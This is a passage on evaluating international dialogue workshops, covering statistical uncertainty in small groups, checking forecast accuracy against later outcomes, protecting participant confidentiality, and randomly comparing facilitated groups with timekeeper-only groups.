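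The 10-point difference is also uncertain. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15, two groups of 16 give a plausible range from about −1 to 21. People who spend two days together also influence each other, which widens the range further. The evaluator should publish the range without calling the result a success or a failure. If five organizers used the same form with different people, they would have 80 participants and 80 people in the comparison group, and could detect a difference of a little under half a standard deviation.

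A change in the forecasts isn't necessarily an improvement. If everyone moves toward the convener's known opinion, they may have heard good arguments or a one-sided selection. The questions therefore need answers that will be known later, so that in three years the evaluator can check whether the participants' forecasts were more accurate than those of people who didn't attend.

Rouhana warns that questionnaires can intrude on a workshop, that many participants resent being experimental subjects, and that keeping research records can breach confidentiality. The organizers should therefore explain the evaluation in the invitation and let people attend without taking part in it. The evaluator can identify forms by code numbers, store the list of names separately from the answers, and not publish averages by country. The evaluator should also not ask anyone to criticize a government. For example,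 a Chinese engineer can safely estimate whether two laboratories will exchange a report, but perhaps not whether her ministry's policy will fail.

This design tests the workshop as a whole, including the dinners. To find out what the facilitator adds, organizers can randomly divide the participants in one session into four small groups, then give two groups a facilitator and two only a timekeeper. Four groups are too few to prove anything, but repeating this at every meeting for several years will give a fair comparison. If the groups with a timekeeper do just as well, organizers can use the facilitators' time for something else.
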